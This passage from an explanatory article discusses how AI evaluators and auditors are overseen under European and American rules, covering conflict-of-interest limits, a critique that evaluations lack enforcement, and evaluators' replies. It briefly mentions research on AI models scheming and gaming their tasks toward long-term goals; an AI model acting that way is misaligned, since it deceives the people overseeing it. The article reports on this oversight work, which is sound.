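Strict independence rules can shrink the supply of auditors. Uuk, of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, suggests phasing in the rules for experts the Commission appoints. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from AI developers if they had no current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. In both periods, they couldn't take a job with a developer for 12 months after their appointment. Uuk also calls for training, dedicated funding and a public register of evaluators. The plan would allow more conflicts of interest in the first two years, when the Commission will also be setting precedents, but without it, very few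 of the experts may have ever seen a frontier model trained.

### When nobody has to act on the results

Some critics think that more auditors would solve the wrong problem. One is Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the AI safety campaign group Torchbearer Community. According to the group's summary of his essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, he argues that even a perfectly reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would halt a model because of an evaluation. He also argues that having evaluators makes it look as if someone is checking the companies. Outsiders then have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

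The argument fits the American laws well. Even if an Illinois auditor reported serious deviations, the developer could release its next model immediately. A favourable report might do some harm, because many people would read "substantially complied" as "safe", when it means only that the company substantially followed rules it had largely written itself.

It fits Europe less well. Signatories of the Code promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the Commission can now order a recall. But the developer still makes the first judgement, and the Commission has to be willing to overrule a powerful company.

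Evaluators concede much of this. Torchbearer Community reports that METR's chief executive has said METR's work so far has not provided meaningful oversight. Evaluators reply that less would be known without their work. Conrad Stosz of the AI Evaluator Forum told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal, which is reassuring and would be hard to learn any other way. Torchbearer Community itself accepts that much of what the public knows about scheming and biological risks comes from evaluators who got access and published their findings.

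Evaluation results have also led to changes that no law required. For example, OpenAI fixed the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. This counters the claim that evaluations achieve nothing, but it doesn't show whether a developer would make a fix that delayed a launch.

Tests rarely prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which would make it hard to reverse the burden of proof as Alfour wants. A regulator that demanded proof of safety today would have to accept weak evidence or block most frontier models. Many critics would be content to see the models blocked, since a drug company also has to wait if it can't show that its product is safe.
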